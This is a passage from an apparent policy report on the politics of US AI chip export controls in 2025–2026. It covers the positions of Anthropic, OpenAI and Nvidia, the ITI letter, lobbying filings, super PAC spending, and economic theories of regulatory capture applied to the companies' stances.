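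The model developers had made this accusation themselves. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic later accused Chinese laboratories of copying on a large scale.

These claims help the case for chip controls because they could explain why Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones even though Chinese developers have fewer chips. If those developers kept up partly by copying, their success does not show that chips are unimportant. They might also struggle to overtake the models they copy.

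But copying itself takes very little compute. Suppose a developer collects a million answers of 5,000 tokens each and uses them to train a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Llama 3.1. The estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

6 × 405 billion × 5 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 0.03% of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1, and 500 H100s could do it in 17 hours. No realistic chip control could keep so few chips out of China, so controls would do little to prevent the copying. They would limit what the developer could do with the copy, because it would still need a good model to start with and enough chips to serve customers afterwards.

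OpenAI and Anthropic could address distillation more directly by identifying and blocking the accounts that collect their models' answers. Both companies also have a commercial reason to complain about distillation, since it lets competitors sell cheaper versions of their work. The complaint is slightly awkward for OpenAI, which had asked the White House to protect its ability to train on other people's copyrighted material.

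### Anthropic leaves the trade group

In July, the three bills seemed likely to get into the Senate's version of the NDAA. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reproduces a news report that all three would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes negotiated before the full Senate debates a bill.

The White House opposed the bills, according to Semafor, but had also given technical assistance on the text. Administrations often help to draft bills they dislike so that the bills are workable if they pass. American Compass and two other conservative groups urged House Republican leaders to keep the bills in the final defence package.

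On 3 September, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, sent a letter asking the House and Senate Armed Services Committees to strip all three bills from the NDAA. Five days later, Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that Anthropic supported the bills and had ended its ITI membership over the letter.

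ITI argued that the bills would weaken America's dominance in world markets and called 18 months "an eternity". Anthropic thought the next two or three years might be decisive, which would make a delay that long valuable and a reason to support the ban.

ITI made a more specific case against tracking in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. It accepted that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but warned that a government mandate would make American technology look controlled by Washington and push foreign customers towards other suppliers.

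This worry is reasonable, especially for a government buying chips for its own data centres, but Nvidia's later conduct weakened it. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require non-US "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use software that can track processors for US government audits. If foreign customers accept that, a tracking law would probably not drive many of them away. Nvidia could still withdraw its requirement more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

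An ITI spokesperson described the letter as the "broad consensus position" of its members, but this does not show what Google or OpenAI wanted. ITI had also objected to burdensome limits on chip exports and cloud access in a 2025 letter, where it explained that its letters express members' collective opinions. OpenAI had asked for stronger chip controls in June, so it either disagreed with the ITI letter or had changed its mind. It could have distanced itself from the letter without leaving ITI, but does not appear to have done so.

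By resigning, Anthropic probably lost some influence on other issues that ITI lobbied on. It also put itself publicly at odds with Google, which rents it computing power, and Nvidia, which had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it. The bills would have done little harm to Anthropic's business, because it sells no chips and had already stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership. But if Anthropic had only wanted to look tough on China, it could have endorsed the bills without leaving ITI.

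### OpenAI goes quiet

Supporters of the bills planned to push for them after the midterm elections and were counting on OpenAI's help. Citing congressional aides and lobbyists who knew OpenAI's position, Politico reported on 20 October that the company had stopped pressing for strict limits on chip sales to China. One aide said that OpenAI had once sided with the bills' supporters but that its position had become "a bit more fuzzy" (summarised in Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*).

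The aides wanted OpenAI's support and may have hoped a critical story would help them get it. But they were also well placed to know whether OpenAI was still lobbying for the bills. Their account fits the public record, since OpenAI's September post on AI policy had not mentioned chip exports.

The change in OpenAI's written policy is less convincing evidence. In March 2025, OpenAI supported "strict export controls" on China and suggested extending them to more kinds of chips. Its June 2026 plan had a single line asking the government to strengthen export controls and did not name China. The plan gave the subject less attention, but asking for stronger controls is not a softer position than asking to keep them strict. Politico also cited an October 2025 letter in which OpenAI asked the White House to loosen some export rules for AI safety testing, but that request is compatible with wanting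 to keep chips from China.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's ties to Nvidia had grown much closer. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. In August, it agreed to be the only chip supplier for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI would lease and to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase.

| Date | OpenAI on chip exports | Ties with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Keep strict controls on China and perhaps extend them | Uses its chips |
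| Autumn 2025 | No apparent position on the GAIN AI Act | Nvidia announces plans to invest up to $100 billion |
| February 2026 | | Nvidia completes a $30 billion investment |
| June 2026 | Strengthen controls, without naming China | |
| August 2026 | | Ohio supply deal and guarantee |
| September 2026 | Remains in ITI; policy post omits chip exports | |
| October 2026 | Reportedly no longer pressing for controls | |
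| November 2026 | Reportedly supports the effort in Congress | |

The August deal probably gave Nvidia more influence than the investment did. Nvidia cannot easily take back money it has already invested, but OpenAI will need its cooperation in Ohio for years. The dates fit fairly well, because OpenAI still asked for stronger controls four months after the investment and left them out of its policy post a few weeks after the Ohio deal. But OpenAI had also been silent about the GAIN AI Act in 2025, so the change may have been more gradual than Politico's account implies.

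Anthropic also took money from Nvidia but kept campaigning for chip controls. It was freer to do so because it rented computing power mainly from Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips.

A lobbyist gave Politico a different explanation, saying OpenAI "got the message" that there was "no appetite to challenge the president at this moment". Trump was close to Huang, and the White House opposed the bills. OpenAI had other reasons to want the administration's goodwill in 2026, including the government's influence over when the company could release new models.

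OpenAI employees also had questions about the change. Noam Brown, a senior research scientist, shared a news story about it in a company Slack channel and asked, "What is our policy on chip exports?" The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy* reports that OpenAI's policy leaders answered him in the channel. His question suggests that OpenAI was no longer campaigning openly for chip controls.

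### The Nvidia scandal and OpenAI's return

On 29 October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Huang acknowledged the relationship and resigned on 12 November, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members, according to Lau and colleagues.

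The scandal drew attention to the licences that the Commerce Department had already granted. *Commerce greenlit over 800,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China* (Carter, 2026) describes records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Lau and colleagues put the total at nearly 880,000 chips by 11 May, none of which had shipped by then. Of these, Alibaba could buy 75,000 and Tencent twice as many. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. The public learned these figures six months later. The AI OVERWATCH Act would have given Congress a chance to object before the licences took effect.

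On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to close a loophole in the chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal. Supporters of the bills still wanted a statute, partly because the department could later withdraw the rule, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

Companies were becoming more cautious too. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks had paused loans for related data-centre projects.

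OpenAI changed course at about the same time. By 12 November, the day Huang resigned, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI supported the effort in Congress to limit China's access to AI chips (Seyfferth, 2026, *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*).

The plans OpenAI was promoting less than two weeks earlier did not include chip controls. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) previewed the campaign that Lehane's team had been preparing since August for the weeks after the midterms. The campaign's four themes were speed limits for powerful AI, better terms for communities near data centres, economic opportunity and international cooperation. Lehane said OpenAI's priorities, especially on frontier safety, were a response to rapidly advancing capabilities.

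The politics had changed a great deal by the fortnight in which OpenAI returned to the subject of chip controls. Democrats had won both houses of Congress, and Republicans were turning on Nvidia. The lobbyist had attributed OpenAI's silence to nobody wanting to challenge the president, but that no longer held in Congress. Advancing capabilities could justify tighter controls, but they do not explain the timing of OpenAI's return, and neither do its financial ties to Nvidia, which had not changed.

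OpenAI may have wanted chip controls all along and waited until it was safe to say so, or it may have joined the side that was about to win. Either way, the bills' sponsors got its support when they needed it less than they had in October.

### The bills in early December

By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the NDAA, while the Senate's version had only got as far as the Armed Services Committee. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. The scandal then made the chip bills much more popular. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported on 24 November that tighter controls might have enough support to survive a veto. Senator Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, predicted that the Banking Committee would "put the screws to these people" even if his party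 lost interest under pressure from Trump.

Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee until January, signalled his support for the bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the defense bill, and only Scott's approval was still needed.

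Huang testified before senators the same day. He acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, a very different answer from the company's "tall tales" remark in 2025. Senator Jim Banks accused him of now claiming to support the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had lobbied to defeat. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

As of 5 December, none of the four bills has become law. Congressional leaders have yet to publish the final NDAA text, and both houses still have to pass it. The Remote Access Security Act is pending separately. To stop the other three bills, Trump would have to veto the whole NDAA. He vetoed an earlier one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

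## What lobbying filings and political spending show

Companies that lobby the US government must report how much they spend and which subjects they raise. The reports sometimes reveal lobbying that a company did not discuss in public. In late 2025, Meta took no apparent public position on the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. But according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), its filing for the last quarter of that year covered bills on AI chip exports, though such filings do not show what Meta wanted Congress to do about them.

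### What a company has to disclose

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires quarterly reports. A company with its own lobbyists estimates its spending to the nearest $10,000, and an outside lobbying firm does the same for its income from each client. The company picks codes for general issue areas, such as TRD for trade and DEF for defence. Under each code, it lists the specific subjects and bills, the lobbyists who worked on them, and the agencies and houses of Congress they contacted.

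Companies do not have to state on the form whether they supported or opposed a bill, and they report one dollar total for all subjects. Anthropic spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, and five of the 25 entries in its longest list of issues mainly concern export controls. It could have spent almost nothing on export controls, or most of the money. An even split across the 25 entries would put about $390,000 towards the five on export controls.

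The Act's disclosure rules also leave out some of the most important conversations. People count as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying, and chief executives rarely do. Nvidia (2026) named five lobbyists in its report for the first quarter of 2026, and Jensen Huang was not among them. Yet Lau and colleagues describe months of lobbying by Huang before President Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China.

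The Act does not cover lobbying of state governments. This is a serious gap here, because the only binding training-run thresholds in the United States are in state laws. California's records fill part of the gap. They are also better in one respect, because companies can register a position on a bill, as Google did with "oppose unless amended" on SB 1047.

### How much the companies spent

These totals are in millions of dollars and cover federal lobbying on all subjects.

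| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Amazon | | 17.9 | 4.4 | |
| Google (Alphabet) | 14.8 | 16.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.3 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia | 0.7 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Most of the 2026 figures come from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. It published the second-quarter totals in *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), and Tech Oversight reproduced its first-quarter totals. Amazon's figure for early 2026 is from Drecksler's *Anthropic spent $1.6M on lobbying in Q1 2026, outpacing OpenAI’s $1M* (2026). For 2025, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* has the totals for Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and Raw Story has those for Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's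 yearly totals are from Ithildin, an unofficial compilation of its filings. The 2024 figures for Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are calculated from the growth rates in these sources. Cells are blank where the sources give no total.

In 2023, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both new to Washington, OpenAI spent about $260,000 on lobbying. Anthropic spent $210,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

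Trackers can reach quite different lobbying totals for the same company. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts Alphabet at $13.1 million for 2025, $3.5 million below Issue One's count. The gap is larger than OpenAI's lobbying budget that year. One tracker probably counted subsidiaries or outside firms that the other left out.

A similar problem affects the newest figures. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports add up to only $4.4 million. The difference presumably comes from adding reports filed by outside lobbying firms. Companies are supposed to include what they pay those firms in their own totals, so adding the two can count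 the same money twice.

Nvidia and Anthropic also report lobbying under different definitions. Nvidia uses one from the tax code that covers state legislatures as well, while Anthropic uses the narrower one in the Lobbying Disclosure Act.

Meta, Amazon and Google spend several times as much on lobbying as the companies that have argued most about chips. Meta still spent the most of the large technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million (Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). But Meta also lobbies on children's online safety and many other issues, so its total is a poor measure of how much it cares about AI rules.

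Nvidia's increase is easier to interpret because most of its specific lobbying concerns exports and the increase came in 2025, the year of the AI Diffusion Rule, the H20 ban and the GAIN AI Act. Its spending rose about sevenfold that year, to $4.9 million, which shows that Nvidia took Washington more seriously than before. But that total is about a tenth of one per cent of what Nvidia earned from H20 sales in a single quarter, so it is a poor measure of how much was at stake.

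Anthropic spent more than four times as much on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 as it did a year earlier. Chip controls and safety rules do not explain the whole increase. Drecksler noted that the company also lobbied heavily on defence procurement and acceptable use of its models, the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon.

### What three filings list

| | OpenAI, last quarter of 2025 | Nvidia, first quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 |
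|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $890,000 | $1.29 million | $1.97 million |
| Chip bills | None | AI OVERWATCH Act, Chip Security Act, Remote Access Security Act | AI OVERWATCH Act, Chip Security Act, MATCH Act |
| Other export items | None | NDAA, export regulations | NDAA, AI Diffusion Rule, export controls and distillation |
| Domestic AI bills | None | None | Bills on children's safety, jobs, military AI and critical infrastructure |
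| Domestic AI in general terms | AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity, copyright, privacy | AI, energy, workforce, competition policy | Legislation and standards, oversight, energy, health care, government purchasing |
| Executive branch contacts | White House, Commerce, Labor | White House offices, Commerce, Treasury, Energy, Defense | White House, Commerce, Treasury |

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) is the least informative because it names no bill. The Revolving Door Project lists the same broad topics for the first quarter of 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) describes a similar list for the second quarter, when OpenAI publicly asked for stronger chip controls.

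This does not prove that OpenAI never lobbied on chips, since "artificial intelligence" is broad enough to include them. OpenAI probably did discuss chip controls with Congress at some point, because the congressional aides who complained in October 2026 that it had gone quiet also said it had once been on their side. One of its outside lobbyists filed more specific reports. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that they named four domestic AI bills from the previous Congress, on subjects such as election deepfakes and risk management in federal agencies, and no chip bill.

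Nvidia did almost the reverse. It named three chip bills and discussed export policy with the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and others. It described its lobbying on domestic AI policy only in general terms and noted that no specific legislation was involved. This fits Nvidia's interests as a chip vendor.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers both chip export controls and domestic compute rules in detail. The MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the Commerce Department are new since the previous quarter's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which already included the AI OVERWATCH Act. The form is ambiguous about the Commerce Department, which put export controls on two of Anthropic's own models in June. A general entry on export controls could cover that dispute as well as Nvidia's chips, and the filing does not separate them.

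Anthropic also did not name the Great American AI Act on the form, though it was an important domestic policy proposal. The act's sponsors released it as a discussion draft that June. Anthropic may have lobbied on the draft under the heading of AI legislation and standards, or it may not have lobbied on it at all.

Nvidia and Anthropic both listed the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act in their lobbying filings. The filings do not show that Anthropic wanted Congress to pass the bills, or that Nvidia belonged to the trade group that asked Congress to drop them.

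### Super PACs and the midterm elections

Companies and their executives also spent money on the 2026 midterms, mostly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future was the main super PAC campaigning for lighter AI regulation. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $12.5 million each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Fox News also names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna as donors. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website says the group claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its election filings that January showed $50.8 million, perhaps because the larger figure included pledges.

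The group said it would support candidates of either party who wanted a national framework for AI. NOTUS called that phrase a euphemism for blocking state AI laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim as stopping state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

Meta set up its own committees, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, and promised them "tens of millions of dollars", according to Issue One. Both focused on state politics.

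Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit with three affiliated super PACs, and another $20 million in late July (Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Public First Action opposed a federal freeze on state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" (WYSU (2026)), as did Anthropic. Anthropic also created AnthroPAC, a conventional political action committee that its employees fund voluntarily (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)).

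Public First Action's funding is harder to trace than Leading the Future's because the group does not have to name its donors. In April, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only disclosed donor. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, before Anthropic's second gift, so about three quarters of the money had come from other sources. Some coverage calls it Anthropic's group, which overstates what the public record shows.

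The two sides spent against each other in a Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had written the RAISE Act. Groups with ties to Anthropic spent $10 million to support him, according to Earle. Bores lost on 23 June. Fortune (2026) counted $22 million in spending by pro-industry groups and nearly $28 million by pro-safety groups across the year's races so far, and concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return.

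These figures also show that not all the money spent on the primaries opposed regulation, contrary to a common complaint. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money" was on the side of no regulation. The industry's side did still have a good deal in reserve. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future ended June with $31.5 million after moving $20 million to its affiliates.

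Three weeks after Bores lost, OpenAI publicly praised the RAISE Act. Brockman's money had helped pay for the campaign against Bores, the act's author. His donation was personal and does not establish what OpenAI wanted, but someone who read only the company's policy posts would miss the connection.

In November, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety groups did well, but that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. These findings can both be right, because voters may care a great deal about a data centre's effect on their electricity bills, but the issue may not decide their vote if both candidates promise to address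 it. The size of the Democratic victory also makes it hard to credit either side's groups with much of the result.

Chip exports played a much smaller part in this spending than domestic regulation did. The two networks mainly disagreed over state laws and what, if anything, should replace them. That makes sense, since a state legislator like Bores can write an AI safety law but cannot control Nvidia's exports. For most of the campaign, chip decisions also lay with a few officials in the White House and the Commerce Department, whom companies could approach without having to influence an election. The Nvidia scandal broke on 29 October, after the groups had spent most of their money.

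### Comments, letters, filings and leaks as evidence

Public comments, such as the March 2025 submissions to the White House, are the best evidence of what a company is willing to ask for under its own name. But a company may leave out anything it would be embarrassed to defend, because it knows that customers, rivals and journalists will read its comment.

The law requires companies to submit lobbying filings even when they would prefer to say nothing, but the filings list the subjects a company lobbied on, not what it asked for. They are most useful when a company has lobbied on a subject it has said nothing about publicly, as in Meta's case.

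A trade group's letter makes the group's position clear but doesn't show which members agree with it. Anthropic showed its disagreement by resigning from ITI over the chip bills, but a member that stays may agree with the group, may have argued against its position and lost, or may not consider the issue important enough to contest.

Leaked documents can show what a company asks for in private. They are biased, because somebody chose to leak them, and a draft may be only an opening offer. People can also request documents from federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used such a request to seek 146 comments that agencies had not published. But the law does not apply to Congress, so nobody could have used it to get a draft bill that a company had shown only to lawmakers.

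The clearest case of a difference between public and private positions is the draft bill that Anthropic privately showed to members of Congress in autumn 2026. It gave the government a narrower power to block models than the company's public framework had suggested. Anthropic may have thought a weaker bill was the most it could get. Its lobbying reports would not have revealed the difference, because they would have described either version as AI legislation.

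Nvidia publicly opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* shows that the company also listed the rule by number in a lobbying filing. Anthropic supported the GAIN AI Act in public and listed it in its filing for the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Both filings are consistent with the companies' public positions but add little on their own, because they confirm only that each company worked on the subject.

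### Studies of the industry's influence

In *Generative Influence*, a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI. Disclosure forms list lobbyists for a whole issue area, not for each subject within it, so a count from those forms can include people who worked only on other subjects in the area.

Bloomberg Government estimated that clients paid lobbyists almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. These clients included groups outside the AI industry, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection and paid more than $1 million. Bloomberg Government said this amount rivalled Nvidia's. Nvidia reported $4.9 million in total lobbying spending that year, so the estimate must count only part of a company's lobbying. Any such estimate depends on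 the analyst's assumptions because disclosure forms do not divide spending by issue.

Tran and colleagues studied what companies tell agencies to test the idea of information capture, in which an industry gains control over regulators by supplying them with more technical material than anyone else can. They collected comments on 40 proposals and requests for information about AI from 10 federal agencies, and had 2,664 left after removing short comments, mass campaigns and unusable files. They used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. In a check against 101 comments they had annotated by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on how the comment presented them.

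Business commenters cited less evidence than others in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Commenters in every group commonly cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of these self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments *alone* allow information capture.

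The word "alone" matters because a company may have more influence through a meeting, or through internal data that it describes without citing a source. The study measures what commenters supplied, not what regulators did with it, and covers only proposals to which an agency later responded in some form, such as a report or guidance.

Research on federal rules in general is mixed on how much comments change them. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Yackee and others showing that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite a study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often discuss a large company's comment mainly to help the rule survive a lawsuit.

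Companies can also influence policy earlier, by shaping the research that others cite. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a prominent article on evidence-based AI policy for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors, including a Meta vice president, had for-profit affiliations. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not show that the affiliations changed the article's conclusions. The comments that Tran and colleagues studied could have the same problem, since a university may cite work that a company paid for.

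Showing that lobbying caused a decision is harder still. When Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill in December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) credited Nvidia. But Amazon and Microsoft had supported the act, and together they spent almost six times as much on lobbying that year as Nvidia did. The White House also sided with Nvidia, and the filings cannot show whether Nvidia's lobbying was the reason.

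## Commercial interest, security belief or political convenience

The companies mostly cite national security as the reason for their positions. Critics usually suspect a financial motive, and some lobbyists think the companies ask for whatever the people in power want to hear. Lobbying filings and public letters don't prove why a company took a position.

If commercial interest explains a company's position, the company should back rules that burden its rivals, resist rules that burden itself, and change its mind when its business changes.

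Security belief rests on two claims. One is that a hostile state's use of AI is a different kind of danger from an American laboratory's, because the state has an army and is not subject to American courts. The other is that a lead over China gives developers time to make AI safe. A company that believes this should support chip controls under any president, even when doing so harms its other interests.

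Political convenience predicts that a company will ask for what the current administration will grant and drop requests that would annoy it.

Commercial interest, security belief and political convenience can each easily be stretched to explain any position a company takes. Commercial interest, for example, can explain opposition to a rule as avoiding costs and support for it as hindering competitors. Each explanation is useful only when it is narrow enough that a company's actions could contradict it.

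### Economic theories of regulation

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. For example, the United States limited oil imports in the name of national defence, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler pointed out that a tariff would have served defence more cheaply, because the government would have kept the money. He thought the refiners preferred quotas even to a cash subsidy, because new refiners would have entered the industry to share the subsidy.

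He tested a rule by asking whether its form suits its stated purpose or the interests of the people who wanted it. The GAIN AI Act does poorly on this test as a security measure. A chip that is dangerous in Chinese hands is just as dangerous after every American customer has bought one, so giving Americans priority makes more sense as an answer to a chip shortage. A flat refusal to sell, which Anthropic requested in December 2025, suits a security purpose better.

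Stigler's article made the idea of regulatory capture famous, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that he never used the phrase in it. An essay in ProMarket criticises him for overclaiming. The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist (2022), in which a rule can make people safer and still favour large companies. Drug testing is an example, since big firms can afford trials that small ones cannot.

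Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain when a company gains from a rule that also raises its own costs. In their model, a leading firm competes with many small ones. When the small firms' costs rise, they sell less and the price goes up. The leader profits if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit, which happens when

ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)] > ΔAC

ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' cost of producing one more unit, and ΔAC is the increase in the leader's average cost. The leader's market share is σ, ε measures how strongly buyers respond to price, and εₛ measures how strongly the small firms respond. If the leader has 60% of the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, the bracket is 2.25. A rule that adds $1 to the leader's average cost then pays off for the leader only if it adds more than $2.25 to the rivals' cost of producing one more unit.

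Chip controls easily pass this test for an American developer. They cost it almost nothing directly and make computing more expensive for Chinese competitors. Those competitors matter commercially. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, which routes requests to different models, to about 61% of usage among its top models. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the market, but an American developer could hardly ignore this shift.

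Safety laws fit the model less well. Audits and compliance staff are mostly fixed costs. They don't rise with each answer a company sells, so they do little to raise prices. They protect incumbents mainly by keeping new firms out, but the state laws exempt most new firms from the expensive duties. Under this theory, a developer has a much stronger reason to want chip controls than audits.

Both theories leave out people who support a rule on principle. Bruce Yandle included them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which he wrote while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Baptists supported laws that closed bars on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold liquor when the bars were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass what the bootleggers wanted.

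The chip bills are backed by a similar coalition of national security groups and companies that would benefit, except that a developer can belong to both camps. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a former official's paper applying Yandle's theory, found that the winning moral arguments varied greatly between administrations. That helps to explain why even Anthropic presented dangerous models as a national security problem in March 2025.

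### What each company has at stake

| Company | Chips it sells | Chips it buys or rents | Data centres abroad | Open-weight models | Nvidia's investment in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Nearly its whole business | Rents some capacity from cloud companies | Mainly its customers' | Releases its own | Not applicable |
| Google | TPUs, partly as a cloud service | Mostly its own TPUs | Many | Some | None known |
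| Amazon | Trainium, as a cloud service | Mostly Nvidia | Many | Some | None known |
| Microsoft | None | Mostly Nvidia | Many | Some | None known |
| Meta | None | Mostly Nvidia | Some, for its own products | Central to its strategy in 2025 | None known |
| OpenAI | None | Rents, largely Nvidia | Growing, through partners | Some, but its main models are closed | $30 billion, plus credit support for a campus in Ohio |
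| Anthropic | None | Rents, mainly Google's and Amazon's chips | Few | None | Up to $10 billion |

China had become a small part of Nvidia's business by late 2026. Nvidia's licensed sales there were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of the $115.8 billion total revenue given in Osmonbekov (2026), *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*. In early 2025, the H20 chip alone had brought in 12% of data-centre revenue. Nvidia's continued opposition to chip controls makes commercial sense only if it was thinking about future sales and about Huawei.

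Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in nine months, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier. It has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI depends far more on its hardware. This is consistent with the fact that only OpenAI has gone quiet about chip controls. Nvidia announced in 2025 that OpenAI would deploy at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Anthropic committed to at most one gigawatt in the deal that brought Nvidia's investment (Anthropic, 2025).

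Anthropic has committed to spend far more with its other suppliers than with Nvidia. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending commitments at about $121 billion with Google and at least $110 billion with Amazon. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so Nvidia's investment would be about 7% of that total even if it reached the full $10 billion. Nvidia probably also gained few votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, says that its strategic partners mainly hold nonvoting shares and that its founders will control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

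Nvidia also needs OpenAI to do well. Nvidia has $118 billion in credit guarantees, of which $105 billion supports the Ohio project. An analyst told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" to a slump in AI, since it would lose chip sales and the value of its investments at the same time. This exposure limits how hard Nvidia could press OpenAI.

The table below asks whether each explanation would have predicted what the companies did.

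| Known position | Commercial interest | Security belief | Political convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia opposes chip controls | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft opposes country caps but backs the GAIN AI Act | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Amazon backs the GAIN AI Act privately | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Google criticises export rules but wants better enforcement | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| Meta opposes controls on open models and takes no position on the GAIN AI Act | Partly | No | Yes |
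| Anthropic supports chip controls throughout | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic asks for binding duties at home | No, unless they hold back rivals | Yes | No |
| OpenAI wants strict chip controls and voluntary rules at home, March 2025 | Yes | Only the chip controls | Yes |
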